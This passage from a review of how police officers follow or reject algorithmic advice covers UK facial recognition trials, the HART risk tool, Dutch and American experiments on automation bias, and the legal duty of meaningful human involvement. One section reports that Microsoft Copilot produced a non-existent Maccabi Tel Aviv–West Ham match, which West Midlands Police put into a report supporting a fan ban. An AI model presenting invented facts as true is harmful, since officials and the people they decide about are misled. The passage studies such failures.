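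Fussey and Murray's account is detailed, but 42 alerts are a small sample. A small team handled all the alerts at each deployment, so one cautious or impulsive officer could change the figures noticeably. The officers also knew an academic was watching. That may have made them more careful than usual, in which case ordinary practice would have been worse, or keener to show that the technology led to arrests.

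### The Met's reply and the age of the figures

The Met saw a draft of the report and chose not to use its right of reply. Thompson (2019) says in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force "attacked the findings" after publication. Thompson also says the Met had commissioned the report, but Fussey and Murray say their funding came from outside the force.

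The "four out of five" in Thompson's headline comes from the eight correct matches among 42 alerts. Fussey and Murray more carefully say that 19% of the matches were "verifiably correct". Calling the other 81% inaccurate counts the 16 rejected alerts and the four people lost in the crowd as errors, although nobody established who those people were. Of the people officers checked, 64% had been wrongly matched.

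These percentages reflect the software, threshold and procedures of 2018 and 2019, not the accuracy of facial recognition in 2026. A better algorithm or a higher threshold could produce far fewer wrong alerts. But greater accuracy would make the operator's job harder in one respect. If 95 of every 100 alerts were right, accepting them all would cause only five wrong stops, but the operator would see wrong matches so rarely that it might be difficult to keep looking for them.

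### Disagreement and professional judgement

In 2019 Babuta and Oswald published *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, the first results of a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. They had interviewed 13 representatives of UK law enforcement agencies and five academics and legal experts, using a common set of questions. They also held two roundtables, one with 16 people from companies that sell police technology and another with 27 from the police, government, universities and campaign groups.

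One police interviewee said that officers often disagreed with the algorithm, and that this was welcome because never challenging it would mean setting aside their professional judgement. Another was less comfortable with professional judgement, saying it "might just be another word for bias".

Both could be right, since officers can override a tool for good or bad reasons. A custody officer might raise a moderate forecast to high because the file records a credible threat, or because the suspect comes from an estate the officer dislikes.

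The interviewee who worried about officers' bias also said that human bias led police to stop and search young black men more often than young white men, and that this bias then entered the algorithm's data and results. On that view, officers may be accepting other officers' prejudices when they defer to the tool and substituting their own when they override it.

A third interviewee described the output getting "into the head" of the officer. This would be hard to detect from case records, because an officer who has seen a high score may read the rest of the file differently and sincerely believe that the file alone justified the decision. Scores can also reach officers who had no part in the assessment. Avon and Somerset Constabulary, for example, let neighbourhood officers look up offenders' risk profiles, recalculated daily, on their mobile devices. Babuta and Oswald warn that people outside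 the assessment can misread a label, such as by assuming that someone rated low risk needs no further help.

These remarks are useful mainly as descriptions of what can happen. Thirteen interviewees can't show how often officers disagree with a tool, and the one who said officers often did was describing colleagues and gave no figures. People who agree to discuss police analytics with a think tank have probably thought about the subject more than most custody officers.

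### Scepticism about predictive tools

*The ‘uberization of policing’* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) examines police scepticism about predictive software through a qualitative study with UK police organisations that were designing or trialling it. The title refers to the idea that software might send officers to places where crime is predicted, much as an app sends Uber drivers to passengers. Sandhu and Fussey found that many officers knew a good deal about the software's limitations, especially errors and biases in the data. Many had become sceptical as a result, and a few were reluctant to use the tools as instructed.

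An officer who distrusts forecasts because police records are incomplete has a reason that might apply to the case in hand, unlike the colleague in Durham who thinks computers don't belong in a custody suite. But the reason is general, and an officer who uses it to dismiss every forecast unread is rejecting them reflexively. For instance, HART's count of intelligence reports was a good reason to doubt the forecast for a suspect with ten vague tips against him, but not for a suspect with none.

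An officer who distrusts a tool for good reasons can still make worse decisions by ignoring it if the alternative is less accurate. Babuta and Oswald cite British field trials in which predictive mapping was around twice as likely as analysts using traditional methods to predict where crime would happen. An officer who ignored the map because its data were flawed could therefore patrol the wrong streets. The evidence for tools that assess individuals was less clear, so distrusting those tools was less likely to lead to worse decisions.

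Sandhu and Fussey conclude that officers still decide for themselves how far to trust predictions, despite promoters' claims that the software replaces subjective judgement. Their account of officers' attitudes is persuasive, but it does not establish how sceptical officers act during a busy shift, when someone who criticised a tool in an interview may follow it anyway. Much of the software they discuss predicts where crime will happen. Sending a patrol to a street is not a significant decision about an identified person, so these attitudes may not carry over to decisions about suspects.

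### False information from Copilot in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police recommended excluding supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The safety advisory group, a local panel that advises on safety at sports grounds, agreed on 16 October.

The force later supported its case with a written report that mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham in November 2023, which never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, lists the match among eight inaccuracies in the report. Someone from the force told his inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

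The invented match attracted the most attention, but it can't have influenced the original decision, because the force wrote the report that mentioned it afterwards. Other false claims came earlier. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the force's letter of 10 October contained questionable information that came partly from an AI search. The letter described disorder in Amsterdam around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match against Ajax in November 2024.

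| Date in October 2025 | What the police gave the advisory group | False or AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | One discrepancy, about burned flags |
| 10 October | Letter to the group's chair | Inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Oral briefing, after which the group advised the ban | None of the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | Written report for a fresh consideration of the ban | The letter's errors, the West Ham match and other false claims |

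The letter's influence is harder to judge. The police did not repeat its errors aloud on 16 October, but the chair had received the letter, and Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. The committee describes the disorder in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for the force, which suggests that exaggerated claims about it could have been influential.

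However, the force had moved towards a ban before it sent the letter. It changed its position after speaking to Dutch police on 1 October and reading official Dutch reports. On 8 October it asked the advisory group to review whether away fans should attend. It also had reliable intelligence that some local people were talking about arming themselves. The Copilot material therefore most likely strengthened a case the force had already decided to make. The written report of 24 October could have mattered more, since the group said it would consider the question entirely afresh, and the ban stayed in place.

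The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police, gives the written report more weight, stating that the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates unless "the decision" means the later choice to keep the ban.

### Many reviewers and no check

Several people could have caught the West Ham error. The silver commander, who was responsible for planning the police operation, prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Any of them could have checked the fixture in a minute, which isn't possible with a prediction that a suspect will reoffend. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

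Some of the reviewers may not have known there was AI output to check, and an officer who receives a claim in an ordinary police document has no particular reason to guard against automation bias. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know about it at first. He told MPs in December and again in January that the force had not used AI, then wrote to correct himself.

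Not all of the report's errors came from Copilot. The report said 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. Guildford later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police said the person thrown into the water, a canal, was a Maccabi supporter.

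Cooke attributed the force's exaggerations to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The case resembles selective adherence, since the false claims all made the fans look more dangerous or the policing more difficult, or added to the fans' apparent history in Britain. But neither Cooke nor the committee reports evidence that staff ignored Copilot when it gave answers they didn't like, which would be needed to call it selective adherence.

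The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC said in August 2026 that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

The ban differs from a typical decision under Article 22 or its police equivalent because it applied to a whole group of supporters, and nobody used software to evaluate any one of them. People also discussed the ban at several meetings, so it would be hard to describe it as solely automated, even though one of its sources was. A right to human intervention would not have helped a supporter who lost the chance to attend, because humans had been involved throughout. The case is better evidence of how an unchecked statement can pass through several layers of human review.

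This case does not show how often that happens. The inquiries examined the decision because it had gone badly wrong and caused a national controversy. Staff elsewhere may have checked hundreds of chatbot answers and discarded the false ones without anyone hearing about it. Inquiry witnesses also have jobs and reputations to protect, though the inspectors could compare their accounts with about 200 documents and with recordings of the meetings.

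### Whether unclear standards cause the uneven use

Babuta and Oswald's interviewees wanted clearer national guidance and leadership on data analytics. One called the existing technology a "patchwork quilt", with different standards in different places. The project's final report, RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, drew on 69 participants and found widespread concern in law enforcement about the lack of official guidance, which respondents saw as an urgent gap.

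This is good evidence that police felt the lack of guidance, but much weaker evidence that the lack of guidance made officers accept or reject advice without thinking. The guidance RUSI recommended covers the whole life of a tool, including its development, testing, evaluation, legal review and the interaction between officer and machine. A chief officer could reasonably want all of that without believing it would change what a custody sergeant does with a score.

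Fussey and Sandhu (2022), in *Surveillance arbitration in the era of digital policing*, come closer to showing how one set of rules could lead to opposite behaviour. They studied how police weigh up the use of new surveillance technology. Some deliberations ended in a belief that officers had licence to extend surveillance, and others in caution because officers feared sanctions from regulators. An unclear rule could plausibly divide officers over algorithmic advice in the same way. However, choosing whether to use a surveillance tool is different from choosing whether to believe its output, and fear of sanctions can make officers cautious even when they understand the rule.

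The facial recognition trials offer a rough test of the claim, because the briefings were clear about human discretion. Officers heard at every deployment that an alert alone was never enough to confirm someone's identity, but the presumption to intervene still developed. Some briefings also undermined the message by overstating the technology's accuracy, and one officer described it as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

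Local procedure was less clear than the principle. Fussey and Murray thought the control room could have been clearer about whether a radio message meant "watch this person" or "stop this person". Officers had also heard different explanations of whether the handheld devices were for finding people or for rechecking matches. Such unclear instructions probably contributed to wrong stops. A better statutory definition of meaningful human involvement would not have fixed the instructions, because an officer in Romford would still not have known from it what a radio message meant.

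Workload and timing are at least equally plausible causes. At the last Romford deployment, one alert arrived a minute after another, while the control room was still dealing with the first. The operators couldn't radio it through, so an officer with a handheld device acted alone and stopped the person, and the match was wrong. In Stratford the difficulty was boredom, with only one alert in ten hours. The team accepted that match, which was also wrong.

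The handheld devices are the best evidence that interface design matters. Technical failures left them mostly unused in Stratford and Soho, and street officers began overruling the control room once they had devices that worked. The share of alerts on which nobody acted fell from eight in 14 in Soho to eight in 23 in Romford. The devices may not account for the whole difference, because the watchlists, locations and support teams also changed, but officers used them to decide on five of the nine attempted stops at the last deployment.

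Poor data better explains why officers reject a tool's output than why they accept it. The officers Sandhu and Fussey studied gave poor data as the reason for their scepticism, and a clearer legal standard would not improve that data. Durham's custody officers often differed from HART before they were shown a forecast, so some disagreement has nothing to do with the tool or the law.

Fear of blame could lead an officer who worries about releasing someone dangerous to accept every high score, and one who worries about a complaint to ignore the same scores. Fussey and Sandhu found such fear in decisions about surveillance. It is reasonable to expect it in custody suites too, but this is an inference.

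The West Midlands case gives mixed support to the argument about guidance. According to the Commons statement in Parallel Parliament (2026), the force had not yet authorised AI and was still considering whether to adopt it. But the force had a dedicated intelligence structure, and Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had never passed through it. Staff following the existing procedures would have had a good chance of catching the invented match.

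Even so, the inspectorate thought national guidance was inadequate. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate asked the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to cover AI in its guidance on managing intelligence, and wanted chief constables to introduce firm quality checks for any intelligence product made with AI. West Midlands Police did not wait for new guidance, and The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports that the force suspended all use of Copilot.

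There is little direct evidence that officers disregard tools because they distrust management. The closest evidence comes from debriefings after the facial recognition trials, where more than one senior officer said that police culture made it difficult for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to act on the street. This is the managers' account, and it concerns how officers treated the public more than how they read alerts. If it is true, though, clearer national standards would face the same obstacle, because the same managers would be communicating them to officers on the street.

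## Experiments on following and rejecting advice

On a real shift, workload, colleagues and faulty equipment all affect how an officer responds to a tool, so the effect of the advice is hard to isolate by observation. Experimenters can isolate it by giving people the same case with different advice. Researchers have done this with Dutch civil servants and police officers, and in more detail with American volunteers recruited online.

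The experiments on officials found less blind obedience than critics of these tools feared. But participants received the advice and the reasons to doubt it together, so the results are limited evidence of how officers would act if they had to look for those reasons.

### Dutch civil servants and predictions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to computers in particular, the first group should have followed the prediction more often, but it did not do so in either the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, or the second, with 904.

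This is a narrow test of automation bias because it only detects whether people follow an algorithm more often than an expert. If 40% of participants followed a doubtful prediction from the algorithm and 40% followed the same prediction from the expert, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though four in ten people in each group had set aside the contrary evidence. A custody officer who accepts a forecast unread is no more involved in the decision if they would also have accepted a colleague's opinion unread.

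The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. The effect was about the same whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The algorithm therefore didn't create the bias, but using it didn't make decisions more neutral, which is often why governments buy such tools.

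Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and published all three experiments as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The civil servants showed no automation bias either. They also didn't show the selective adherence found among the public, and if anything, their responses leaned in the opposite direction.

This may be because the third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. Civil servants might always have differed from the public, or they might have recognised what the survey was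 about and answered more carefully than they would at work.

If the scandal did change their answers, selective adherence is less fixed than a personality trait, and publicity or training could reduce it. The scandal's effect might also fade as people forget it. Either way, the finding from the general public may not hold for officers.

### Dutch police officers and escape routes

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report the experiment closest to police work. They asked officers to help close off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. Its design followed a system the Dutch police were developing.

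Interviews had established which location officers would normally prefer. For the cash machine robbery, they preferred the one near the motorway because, they said, these robbers almost always escape in fast cars. Selten and colleagues then randomly varied whether the system recommended the preferred location or the other one, and whether it gave a short explanation. About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses in total.

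Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

| Recommendation | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment more than advice that contradicted it, by a little under 0.4 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Trust in contradictory advice was also well above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues' own figures don't support the word "only" in their conclusion that police officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

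The evidence about officers' choices is weaker than the evidence about their feelings. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location, so a difference of 0.4 points would raise the odds by about 10%. An officer with a 50% chance of following the advice would then have about a 52% chance. Matching advice may well have affected choices in other ways, but the main analysis doesn't compare how often officers followed each kind of recommendation.

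Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because an officer who follows a recommendation to go to the motorway might have gone there anyway. Selten and colleagues included a group that received no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because its data couldn't be used to test their registered hypotheses. Comparing the other officers with that group could have shown how many changed their choice when the system disagreed with them.

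Neither location was the right answer, so the experiment also can't measure over-reliance or under-reliance. An officer who rejects unexpected advice might be correcting a mistake or ignoring a useful warning. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that officers' discretion can catch faulty recommendations but can also prevent a carefully designed system from correcting an officer's prejudice.

Explanations raised average trust slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. With so few officers, the results are compatible with anything from a small loss of trust to a gain of about 0.4 points. A gain of that size would be as large as the effect of matching advice, so the experiment does not show whether explanations matter to officers.

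The officers rated the scenarios fairly realistic, averaging 5.2 out of 7. But deciding where to position a patrol car is much less personal than deciding whether to prosecute someone, and the officers had no suspect in front of them whose age, ethnicity or manner could affect how they read the advice.

### Volunteers with a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used a task more like the one HART was built for. They recruited 554 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or miss a court date. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts.

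Participants earned more for accurate estimates. Each estimate scored 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. If a defendant caused no problems, an estimate of 0% scored 1, an estimate of 50% scored 0.75 and an estimate of 100% scored 0.

| Who made the estimates | Average accuracy score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
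| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false positive is a defendant who caused no problems but whose estimated risk was above the 50% threshold. Participants were more accurate when they saw the model's score, but they achieved only about 59% of the possible improvement. Fewer than a quarter did better than the model on the 25 cases they each assessed.

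Green and Chen asked participants how they had used the score, and 156 described a strategy. About half started from the score and adjusted it, and 37% made their own judgement first. The ten people who followed the score completely were the most accurate group, and the nine who ignored it were the least accurate.

The experiment shows that people add errors when they adjust a score using the information behind it. The profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so participants had no independent information with which to correct the forecast. A custody officer may have such information, such as a violent conviction in another force's records, so the experiment does not show that officers should copy the forecast.

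Volunteers were also not very good at the task. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.75, almost as much as the participants without the model. Durham's custody officers, by contrast, forecast nearly as accurately as HART, so an officer who ignored HART would have lost little accuracy.

### The influence of the score on black and white defendants

To measure how strongly the score affected estimates, Green and Chen compared the two groups' answers about the same defendant:

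influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (model's score − average estimate without it)

Influence measures how far seeing the model's score shifted participants' estimates towards it. A value of 0 means participants disregarded the score, and 1 means they adopted it. For example, if participants without the score estimated a defendant's risk at 30%, the model's estimate was 50%, and participants who saw the score answered 42%, the influence was 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the model somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

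When the score was lower than participants would have guessed, it influenced their estimates about black and white defendants almost equally. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. This greater readiness to accept unfavourable scores for black defendants is very similar to selective adherence.

Green and Chen describe this as a 26% stronger influence, which makes the effect sound larger than it was in practice. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This 1.2-point gap could be due to chance, although a second analysis that treated every estimate separately found a similar gap that was statistically significant. A small difference can still matter when a court or police force handles thousands of people, especially near the threshold between two outcomes.

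Participants also estimated above the score more often for black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white defendants (22%), and below it less often (29% compared with 37%). But once Green and Chen accounted for age, criminal record and similar facts, race was no longer significantly associated with these departures from the score. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, and the black defendants had more of both on average.

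The model had already taken those arrests into account, so the participants were counting them twice. A custody officer could easily do the same by changing a moderate forecast to high because of the suspect's long record. HART relied mainly on offending history, so the officer would be adding nothing new. In a case file, this override would look like independent judgement supported by a specific and truthful reason.

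*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's results on race with those of Dressel and Farid, who found that race did not affect people's predictions of reoffending. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Dressel and Farid compared human predictions with an algorithm's, while Green and Chen studied people who had the algorithm's help. Someone might treat defendants equally when working alone and still be quicker to believe a high score when the defendant is black.

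### Whether people can tell when the tool is accurate

Officials can use discretion well only if they have some idea when to trust the tool. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it performed on the cases they saw. Their ratings of its fairness were no more reliable. Participants who felt more confident about their own estimates were, on average, slightly less accurate. They did, however, have a reasonable idea of how much the score had influenced them.

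The test was hard because participants did not learn what had happened to each defendant before moving on to the next. Over only 25 cases, much of the variation in the model's accuracy would also have been luck, which people can't reasonably be expected to detect from a set of profiles. But officers often work under the same conditions, since they decide on the night and may never find out whether the forecast was right.

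*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes a larger experiment, with 1,156 people in the pretrial task and 732 in a similar task about loan defaults. Each person judged 40 cases, either without a score or with one of five versions of the tool, including one that revealed the outcome after every estimate. The score made people more accurate in almost every version. People could not judge the model's accuracy well in any version, or rely on it more when it was more reliable. Racial bias also persisted in every version of the pretrial task; the loan data didn't record race.

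In the pretrial task, about 32% of the defendants in the sample had been arrested again or missed court. A person who answered 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78 on average, which is higher than the participants' 0.768 and lower than the model's 0.803. People who do worse than a single fixed answer are unlikely to recognise which of a model's scores are wrong, though judges know their local courts and might avoid some of the participants' mistakes.

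### From estimating risk to making a decision

An officer deciding whether to divert a suspect from prosecution may consider the victim's wishes, the suspect's age or the effect on his children, as well as risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk relative to other considerations. They asked 2,140 volunteers to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans.

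Volunteers who saw a score in the release task reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, those who saw a score became more cautious in general, which reduced the amount of aid by 8.3%. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract of a talk about the joint research, also reports greater risk aversion among participants who saw scores.

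This effect would not appear in any measure of over-reliance, because a volunteer could estimate the risk perfectly and still give it too much weight. It would also be difficult to fit into the legal test. A custody officer who reads the whole file, questions the forecast and then gives reoffending more weight than they would have without it has been involved in the decision in every ordinary sense, even though the tool influenced what they thought the decision was about.

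### Why people abandon algorithms and why they prefer them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published the best-known experiments on rejecting advice in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, they asked participants to forecast outcomes, such as how well business school applicants would do in their degrees, and then to choose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Some participants had first watched the algorithm make forecasts and seen that it was sometimes wrong.

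Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. The algorithm was more accurate than the human forecasters, but participants seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the algorithm's.

Losing some trust in a tool after an error is reasonable. If a custody officer knows nothing about a new tool, a badly wrong first forecast is useful evidence about its accuracy. But if the officer knows that the tool was right in 75 of the last 100 cases, one more error lowers its record only to about 74%. Abandoning it then makes sense only if the officer's own judgement was already about as good.

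Logg, Minson and Moore reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answers. People changed their estimates more when told the advice came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from other people.

The two sets of experiments tested different conditions. Logg and colleagues' participants didn't see the algorithm make mistakes before using its advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' main comparison was also between two outside sources of advice, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm's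 advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate.

| Condition | People tend to follow the algorithm when | People tend to reject it when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of errors | They haven't seen it fail | They have watched it make mistakes | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| The alternative | They would otherwise rely on someone else | They would otherwise rely on themselves | Logg and colleagues |
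| Expertise | The subject is unfamiliar | They make such forecasts for a living | Logg and colleagues |
| Fit with prior beliefs | The advice confirms what they think | The advice contradicts it | Selten and colleagues, for trust |

Three of these conditions suggest that an experienced custody officer will tend to reject a forecast, because the officer has their own opinion, regards it as expert and will sometimes disagree with the forecast. A newly recruited visa caseworker with a long queue of unfamiliar cases is more likely to accept a tool's advice. Two officials could therefore treat similar tools in opposite ways even if they understand the law the same way.

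Automation bias also seems to need time to develop. Selten and colleagues point out that it occurs mainly in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, such as aviation, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest that reliability and familiarity matter. A pilot who has seen an autopilot work for years has good reason to stop checking it, and so misses the rare failure. None of the experiments on Dutch officials lasted long enough to produce this habit.

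The errors that officers see also depend on what happens after the decision. In HART's 2013 test, high forecasts that weren't followed by a serious offence were more than twice as common as low or moderate forecasts that were. An officer would be much more likely to notice the second kind, because the suspect would be back in custody for a violent crime. If someone with a high forecast returned to custody for shoplifting, the forecast might even look right. If officers react as Dietvorst's participants did, they would lose confidence in low or moderate forecasts faster than in high ones. Nobody tested this in Durham, but it would produce selective adherence even if officers had no prejudice about particular groups.

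Results from the version of Green and Chen's tool that revealed every outcome offer some indirect support for Dietvorst's account. In the pretrial task, participants who used this version did no better than those who had no score. They may have abandoned the model when they saw it fail, as Dietvorst's participants did. They may also have drawn too many lessons from individual cases, such as raising every estimate for young men after one of them missed court.

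### Explanations and more recent experiments

Newer experiments suggest that people respond to signs of quality that have little to do with whether the advice is right. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how members of the public respond to recommendations from police algorithms. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. Explanations of every kind increased trust and trusting behaviour.

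Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may have appreciated the government's effort, whatever the explanation contained. This would be welcome on a police website but worrying in decision support, because explanations that increase trust regardless of their content will increase reliance on wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The same problem appeared in the 2026 used-car experiment, where the cue was agreement between the system's two assessments.

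These results differ from those of Selten and colleagues, whose officers didn't trust explained recommendations significantly more. The members of the public were receiving a service and may have had no strong view of their own, whereas the officers already had an idea of where the robbers would go. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' second experiment also had eight times as many participants as Selten and colleagues' study, so it could detect a much smaller effect.

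These experiments all used scores, estimates or brief recommendations, so they may not show how officers treat the fluent paragraphs of a system such as Copilot. A chatbot can give equally convincing reasons for true and false statements. If people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, they should find this kind of output harder to reject than a bare score.

### Experiments and the clarity of the legal standard

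An experiment could test whether a vague standard causes uneven use. Researchers would give officers the same files and the same advice, but tell half of them only that their involvement must be meaningful and tell the other half precisely what that requires. If the second group accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones, the clearer wording would have helped. The experiments described here varied the source, content or presentation of the advice, but left the participants' duty the same.

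Green and Chen's first experiment provides some evidence that people who all understand their task can still use an algorithm's score unevenly. Every participant received the same instructions, had to pass a comprehension test and had the same financial incentive to be accurate. On average, they rated the clarity of the task 4.4 out of 5. Yet some followed the score completely, some ignored it and most did something in between.

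The instructions told participants how to predict risk and how they would earn their bonus, but left them to decide how much weight to give the score. Someone who blames the legal standard could fairly reply that a clearer rule would limit this freedom. Requiring everyone to start from the score, or to write down their own view first, would probably make people behave more uniformly, but it might not improve their decisions, because everyone could make the same mistake.

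In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviewed 41 laws, official guidelines and documents about particular tools, and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. He concluded from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. If he is right, a clearer duty would solve only part of the problem. A custody officer can follow an instruction to open the file and search the national records, but may be unable to recognise a wrong forecast, however precisely Parliament words the duty.

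Green's conclusion is somewhat stronger than these experiments support. The volunteers who failed to correct the risk score had no additional information, and the Dutch officials could resist advice that conflicted with other evidence. People seem much better at noticing when a recommendation contradicts a fact they know than when a statistical forecast is unreliable.

### Volunteers, written scenarios and work under pressure

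In a written scenario, the researcher chooses which facts appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants the evidence against the prediction, so nobody had to search for it. A custody officer on a night shift has to decide whether to open another database. Officers who would reject a forecast if they saw a contrary record may never see that record, because the forecast has made further searching seem unnecessary. Experiments of this kind therefore probably underestimate automation bias at work.

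The stakes are different too. Green and Chen's volunteers could earn at most eight cents for a perfect estimate, and the typical participant finished the whole study in 12 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute for each defendant. Caseworkers with large backlogs may be just as hasty. The bigger difference is in the consequences of a mistake. The bonus penalised overestimates and underestimates in the same way, whereas fear of blame might lead officers to accept high forecasts and override low ones more often than volunteers do.

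Working in a real institution can also make people less likely to follow advice. Green and Chen describe how judges in Kentucky responded when, from 2011, the state required them to consider a risk assessment. The tool recommended releasing 90% of defendants immediately without bail money, but the share whom judges released without bail money rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. Although online volunteers had moved more than halfway towards a score, the judges mostly kept to their previous practice, perhaps because they distrusted the tool, knew facts it didn't take into account or feared being blamed for a release that went wrong.

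Officers who take part in a survey may also differ from those who don't. Fewer than a third of the officers whom Selten and colleagues approached completed a scenario, and those with strong views about technology may have been more or less willing to answer. The participants worked alone and without the time pressure of a real pursuit, whereas police in the field, as Selten and colleagues point out, often work in small teams and have to decide quickly. An officer who would question the recommended location on a questionnaire might drive to it without question when a colleague is already on the way.

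## Legal consequences of following or rejecting advice without thought

An officer who accepts a tool's advice unread can put their employer in breach of data protection law, public law and equality law at once. Rejecting the advice unread carries much less legal risk, because the rules on automated decisions don't cover rejection and the public law principles that might cover it are mostly weak. The risk is greater if the rejections affect one group of people more than another.

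### Two legal routes

The statutory safeguards and the tighter limits on sensitive data now apply to a significant decision only when it is made without meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, on the UK Constitutional Law Association blog, that a decision with such involvement is exempt even when AI materially influences the outcome.

Other law applies on both routes. According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), legal guidance from London's local government technology office, all automated decision-making must comply with the wider data protection principles, equality law and administrative law. For the police, these principles include using data lawfully and fairly and keeping it accurate, and a force must be able to show that it does so.

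An organisation can therefore provide every safeguard in Article 22C and still act unlawfully. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) advises public bodies to ask first whether they have the legal power to automate decisions. Lord Sales is a Supreme Court justice, but he was giving a lecture to government lawyers, so his views carry weight without being binding. His question matters more now that data protection law usually permits automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D regulate the use of personal data, and they don't transfer a power that another Act gives to a particular official. If an Act requires a housing officer to decide, a council that leaves the decision to software may be acting unlawfully because the officer didn't make it, even if the council explains the result well.

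People challenge errors of this kind through judicial review, in which a court examines how the authority reached its decision but does not normally reconsider the merits. A successful claimant usually gets a fresh decision, which may lawfully be the same. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, the High Court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Suppose a custody officer accepts a high-risk forecast without opening the suspect's file, which contains a recent violent conviction. The officer may have acted unlawfully, but the suspect could easily gain nothing by proving it.

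### Fettering of discretion and improper delegation

Officials who have discretion must use it. They should consider each case on its merits and be prepared to depart from a policy where the circumstances justify it. An authority may adopt a general policy, as long as it doesn't refuse to listen to someone whose case is unusual. An official who applies a policy or recommendation too rigidly to consider the individual case commits an error known as fettering discretion.

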